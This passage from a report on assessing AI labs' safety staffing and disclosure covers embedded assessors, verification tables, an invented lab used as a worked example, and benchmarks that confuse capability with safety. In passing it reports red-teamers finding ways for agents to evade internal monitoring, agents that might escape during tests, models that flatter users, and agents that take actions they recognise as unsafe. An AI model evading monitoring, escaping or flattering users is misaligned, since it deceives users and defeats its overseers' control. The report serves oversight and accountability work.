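| Illinois SB 315 | Nothing | Nothing | Three contacts; auditor assesses the authority of senior staff |
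| EU Code, safety chapter | Must be appropriate; no minimum | Must be appropriate; no minimum | Clear responsibilities at every level |

### Assessors inside the labs

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator to whom a lab gives access to its internal work and some right to publish findings. In July, the Future of Life Institute found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. It also found that OpenAI's outside tests finished only after many OpenAI staff were already using the model. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced arrangements that address part of this problem.

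In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The other three are Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire, which works on interpretability. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

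Even without a veto, a lab can weaken an outside report considerably by redacting it. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's October report on AI research at the company had to take the report's main conclusions on trust. That is still better than trusting Anthropic alone, since METR would damage its reputation by endorsing a false claim.

A delay could matter more than a redaction. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first saying that the model might be Critical. If an assessor had found a serious fault on the day of that statement and agreed to wait a month before publishing it, customers would have had the model before the warning. OpenAI can only request a delay, so an assessor could refuse, but one that hopes to keep its access has some reason to agree.

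Inside access can reveal things that a survey doesn't. In the survey, OpenAI told the institute that its monitoring system ran across all its standard internal coding agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs at all when the test began. OpenAI's survey answer may still have been true, because a training run isn't a standard deployment, but someone reading only the survey would have had no reason to suspect the gap. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to reinforcement learning runs of its most capable models.

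Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose them or end their visit. Even they miss problems. When JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades in London in 2012, its main US regulator had roughly 65 examiners at the bank. METR's six people can't follow everything at Anthropic, so what they choose to examine matters as much as their right to publish.

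Independence is harder to secure when assessors depend on labs for money or future work. The Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for offering to pay outside testers. Goodfire has an unusual conflict of interest because Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in it in 2025. Having four assessors helps because OpenAI would find it difficult to influence them all without somebody objecting. It helps less if each sees a different part of the company and none is responsible for judging whether the safety staff as a whole are sufficient.

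### What outsiders can now verify

A lab's safety capacity consists of people, computing power, time and authority. The next table separates what outsiders can check from what they mostly have to take on trust.

| Part of safety capacity | Outsiders can check | Rests mainly on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| People | That a team exists, from named staff, papers and job advertisements | How many people it has and how they spend their time |
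| Computing power | Very little | The share that goes to safety work |
| Time | Release dates and whether the safety report came out on time | How long testers had with the final model |
| Authority | Who makes the decision under the published framework | How often safety staff have delayed or stopped a launch |

For all four, outsiders can check the results of the work more easily than the resources behind it. They can attack a released model, count the harmful images a chatbot posts in public, and compare a new framework with the old one. They can't test a model that only the lab's staff use, and the greatest risks of losing control may come from such models.

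From 2028, the Illinois audits should improve the evidence on authority. The EU's AI Office can already ask about resources, though it may never publish the answers. Embedded assessors could check all four parts today if their agreements allowed it. For example, METR's staff could ask Anthropic's safety researchers whether they had enough chips and whether they had ever tried to delay a launch.

The computing power used for safety will probably remain the hardest to verify, because checking it requires detailed records and a decision about which experiments count as safety work. The number of safety staff is much easier to verify. Once the lab and an auditor had agreed on a definition, the auditor could check the number against the payroll in a few days. Publishing the number would reveal no technical secrets, but none of the three state laws requires a lab to publish it.

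## How can a reader assess a fast-growing lab step by step?

A reader can reach a rough judgement of a lab, even without seeing its payroll, by asking seven questions in order. The order matters because each answer affects what counts as a good enough answer to the next. For example, a lab with a weak model and a few thousand users doesn't need many safety staff, and even a large safety team helps little if it gets only two days to test a new model.

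| Question | Best evidence | Weaker substitute | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the lab train, and who uses it? | Its own figures for compute, users and product features | Outside estimates from chip purchases and app downloads | Compute or users multiply while the safety plan stays the same |
| Does each necessary safety job have a named owner and enough people? | Staff numbers for each job, checked by an auditor | Team pages, papers and job advertisements | Nobody owns a job that the product clearly needs |
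| What computing power and testing time do they get? | Compute records and dated test logs | Release dates and testers' own accounts | Testers had only days with a much more capable model |
| Can they delay a release? | A list of releases they delayed | A written rule that gives them the power | Whoever runs the launch can overrule them in private |
| Do staff stay, and can they object? | Interviews with present and former staff | A whistleblowing policy and a record of departures | Several people who left describe the same ignored warning |
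| What did the lab do when a promise became costly? | A dated loss that the lab accepted | Cheap promises that it kept | The lab rewrote the promise shortly before it applied |
| Who outside has checked? | An assessor with inside access and the right to publish | Outside tests of the released model | Only the lab's own reports exist |

### Reading the answers

To assess staffing, a reader can list the jobs the product requires and put a name or job title beside each. One person can own two jobs in a small company, but if the same name appears beside five, most of those jobs probably get little attention.

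Short testing periods are common even at large labs. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access that any outside tester had before a release. Both answers it published were "more than two weeks", although companies could also choose "more than three weeks". It also asked whether companies had released the same version they tested. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing, and that the model card summary didn't mention them. Such changes are probably harmless, but outsiders can't assess them unless the lab discloses them.

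Vague rules about who can stop a release are also common. The institute's reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives. They also noted that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions. So a lab's record of actually delaying releases is much better evidence than its rules.

A reader can also check how a lab handles objections from staff. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes a safety culture as one that allows a junior pilot to override a senior one when safety demands it. It warns that companies can't install such a culture like an operating system. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta's policy scored reasonably well for quality, but reviewers marked the company down for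 enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

A reader should look at more than one occasion when a promise became hard to keep. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. According to The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, and OpenAI evaded the rule. OpenAI's survey answers suggest a narrower reading of the rule, in which the danger comes from combining cyber skills with other abilities, such as working alone for long periods. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it also shifted resources towards safety. Looking at only one of these events would give a misleading impression of the company.

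When outsiders have checked a lab, the reader needs to know what they examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's findings about one product may not hold for the whole company. The flagship chatbot may be well protected while an internal model with wider permissions is not, or the lab may relax a filter a week after the audit. Audits of whole organisations are still uncommon, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so the lack of one doesn't show that a lab is more careless than most.

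### An invented lab

Larkfield is an invented company with 300 employees, six of whom work on safety. Its chief executive has written a book on AI risk. Its chatbot has 20 million weekly users and can't make images. Larkfield trained its latest model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as much as the year before. Frontier labs as a group increase their training compute about fivefold a year. Another tenfold increase would make Larkfield's training run four times as large as the largest one that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026.

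Of the six people, two test models, three build safeguards and one answers abuse reports. Nobody visibly works on alignment research or on protecting the model's weights.

If signs of suicidal planning are as common among Larkfield's users as among OpenAI's, and reviewers see 1% of those cases, they will have about 300 to read each week. Two people could read that many, but round-the-clock cover takes five. The smallest roster for a lab with a chatbot and an image generator had 24 people. Larkfield has no image generator, so it could perhaps manage with four fewer, or 20, but it is about 14 people short of that.

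The other answers are no better:

- Outside testers had five days with the latest model, and Larkfield doesn't disclose how much compute its safety staff get.
- The chief executive decides on releases after hearing from the safety team, which has never publicly delayed one.
- One safety employee left last year without comment, and the company has no published whistleblowing policy.
- No promise has become costly yet.
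- No outsider has had access to its internal work.

Larkfield has too few safety staff to handle everyday harms. However able they are, they can't respond to emergencies at night and still do the other work.

Larkfield is unprepared for the catastrophic harms its next model could cause. Its two testers have other duties and can't cover biological, chemical, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and the model's weights may be poorly protected against theft. Its present model is less worrying, because other labs have released models trained with similar amounts of compute without a known catastrophe. That record is much weaker evidence for the safety of a model trained with ten times as much.

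### Changing one fact at a time

Each row of the next table changes one fact about Larkfield and keeps the rest.

| Change | Everyday harms | Catastrophic harms |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive never wrote the book | Still inadequate | Still unprepared |
| 3,000 employees instead of 300 | Still inadequate | Still unprepared |
| 20,000 users instead of 20 million | Probably adequate, with someone on call | Still unprepared |
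| 20 trained contractors handle abuse and crisis cases | Probably adequate | Still unprepared |
| Training compute stops growing | Still inadequate | Uncertain |
| The head of safety can block releases, and once did so for six weeks | Still inadequate | Uncertain |
| An embedded assessor finds the dangerous-capability tests and security sound | Still inadequate | Probably prepared for a similar model |
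| 60 safety staff instead of six, spread across all the jobs | Probably adequate | Uncertain |

The procedure doesn't depend on the book. If the workforce grows tenfold and the safety team stays the same, the team's share falls from 2% to 0.2%, though the growth weakens any excuse that the company can't afford more safety staff.

Under the same assumptions, a product with 20,000 users would produce one case for review about every three weeks, so an on-call engineer could cover the nights. But even if the product had no users, a thief could steal the model's weights, or an agent could escape during an internal test.

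Hiring is the only change in the table that improves both verdicts. The verdict on catastrophic risk is still uncertain, because 60 people without compute, time or the power to delay a release may find a danger and be unable to act on it. The six-week delay also improves that verdict because it shows that someone at Larkfield has stopped a launch, though the small team may miss the next danger.

### What silence means

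Larkfield doesn't disclose how much compute its safety staff get. It might be protecting a secret or hiding a low number, or it might be too young to keep good records. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, so poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

When a lab hasn't published something, a reader can narrow down the reasons by asking how publishing it would harm the company. Secrecy about security is reasonable, but silence about who runs safety suggests neglect or that nobody has the job. The reader can also check whether similar companies have published the same information and whether the lab replied when someone asked for it.

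A reader can also compare what a lab discloses now with what it disclosed before. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists cases in which companies disclosed less than they had a year earlier. For example, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but disclosed nothing on that question in 2025. There may be an ordinary commercial reason for this, but a company's youth can't explain why it stops answering a question it has answered before. A new company deserves some patience, perhaps until its second major release. Larkfield's age is a poor excuse because it has already trained two models and attracted 20 million users.

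The reader should then mark the answer as unknown, rather than as a zero, and work out the verdict twice, once assuming a good answer and once assuming a bad one. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) did something similar when some models gave unusable answers to a safety test. They calculated the scores once with every unusable answer counted as safe and once with every one counted as a failure.

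Larkfield hasn't disclosed its compute budget or whether it uses contractors. A generous compute budget wouldn't improve the verdict on catastrophic risks, because two testers can't make full use of it. But 20 contractors would reverse the verdict on everyday risks, so a reader who can send Larkfield only one email would learn more by asking about contractors.

### How confident a reader can be

Brundage and colleagues call public information "valuable but insufficient" and propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors spend weeks or a few months on one system and get an organisation chart, a list of key staff and access to several versions of the model. The next level takes at least months and adds records of compute allocation and release decisions, and interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff. Audits at these two levels can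 catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. The two higher levels were not yet feasible in January 2026.

A reader with only public sources is below the lowest level. This limits favorable verdicts more than unfavorable ones. Anyone can work out that six people can't do the work of 20, and few secret documents other than a contract with a moderation company could change that conclusion. But to conclude that a lab is well prepared, the reader has to trust that its tests, security and decisions are as good as it claims.

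A reader might be about 80% confident in the verdict on Larkfield's everyday harms, and 65% confident that it is unprepared for catastrophic ones. If all the public evidence had been favourable, the reader would struggle to justify more than 60% confidence that the lab could handle catastrophic risks. These percentages are judgements, and someone who knew the company could reasonably adjust them by ten points or more.

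### Relabelling and publishing

A lab that knows the seven questions can try to look good on them without becoming safer. The cheapest way is to change job titles. If Larkfield called 24 of its chatbot engineers "safety engineers", its safety staff would rise from six to 30 and their share from 2% to 10%, while everyone did the same work as before. New departments can mislead in the same way. Scale AI launched a Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, but earned no point for empowering a trust and safety team in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

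A reader can check for relabelling by looking for work the company didn't do before. For example, a journalist who finds a harmful output on a Sunday night can report it and time the response.

A lab can also release a long report of test results without explaining why they mean the model is safe. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* makes this criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the post, models often seemed to do well on tests of dangerous biological and cyber skills, and the companies usually didn't explain why such results indicated safety. A useful report would specify in advance which results would stop the release.

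### Capability gains presented as safety

The subtlest trick is to present a more capable model as a safer one. To measure how easy this is, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests, such as mathematics and medical questions, into one capability score for each model. They then ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% no relation, and −100% the reverse order.

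| Safety benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its rules | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinions | −67% |
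| WMDP, biosecurity section | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability and training compute. After increasing its compute tenfold, Larkfield could probably announce its best TruthfulQA score even if its six safety staff had done no work that year. Its model could probably also provide more accurate information about biological weapons, and Larkfield could leave that out of the announcement.

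A more truthful model is still better for users, whatever caused the improvement. But the score doesn't show that the safety team achieved anything, or that the model is less dangerous overall. It is fairer to compare the same model before and after a safety method, or two models of similar capability. Ren and colleagues doubted that researchers would stick to such comparisons once a benchmark became popular, and preferred benchmarks that don't reward capability.

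The table also separates knowledge from behaviour. Capable models are better at recognising what is right, but in these tests they were more likely to flatter the user. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) later reported a similar gap in several benchmarks, where agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway.

Wang and colleagues found that a safety benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on how the benchmark is scored. In R-Judge, for example, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels them safe or unsafe. When safe and unsafe records had equal weight, R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test. The correlation fell to 0.16 when the score counted only how often the model correctly labeled safe records.

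R-Judge's official score, called F1, has a worse problem. It combines the precision and recall of the model's "unsafe" labels. In this benchmark, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" is therefore right 52.7% of the time and misses nothing, so its precision is 0.527 and its recall is 1:

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

That is higher than five of the 21 real models they tested, although the program can't tell safe from unsafe at all.

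A lab can also choose to report the benchmark on which its model scores best. Among the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, which measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but the worst at recognizing safe records as safe on R-Judge. These results are compatible because the tests measure different things, but a company could report whichever it preferred as its "safety" result.

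Even an honestly reported refusal rate can mislead, because it doesn't show how often users make each kind of request. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks researchers already knew about and 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates. They suggest multiplying a model's failure rate for each kind of request by how often users make it. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful ones, which look like similar results. But hateful requests were almost three times as common, so the model would comply with about six times as many of them. This calculation still leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may matter more than six hateful ones.

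### What is hardest to fake

The question about outside checks is the hardest of the seven to answer falsely, provided that the outsiders choose their own tests. Unlike a public benchmark, an attack that nobody has described to the lab is hard to prepare for. An assessor inside the company is even harder to fool, especially one who can criticise the terms of access. For instance, *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) says that METR is free to state publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions are justified.

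Delays that set the lab back are also good evidence, especially if the lab had already announced the rule that required them and outsiders can see what it lost. A lab can't easily fake accounts from former staff if several people independently describe the same events, but it can suppress those accounts with legal agreements.

A lab can easily inflate its safety staff numbers unless an auditor checks what each person does. It can more easily exaggerate its commitment to safety through frameworks and benchmark scores it picked itself, and most easily through a chief executive's speech. Lawsuits may make false claims more expensive. Neely reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. No court has yet ruled on those allegations.
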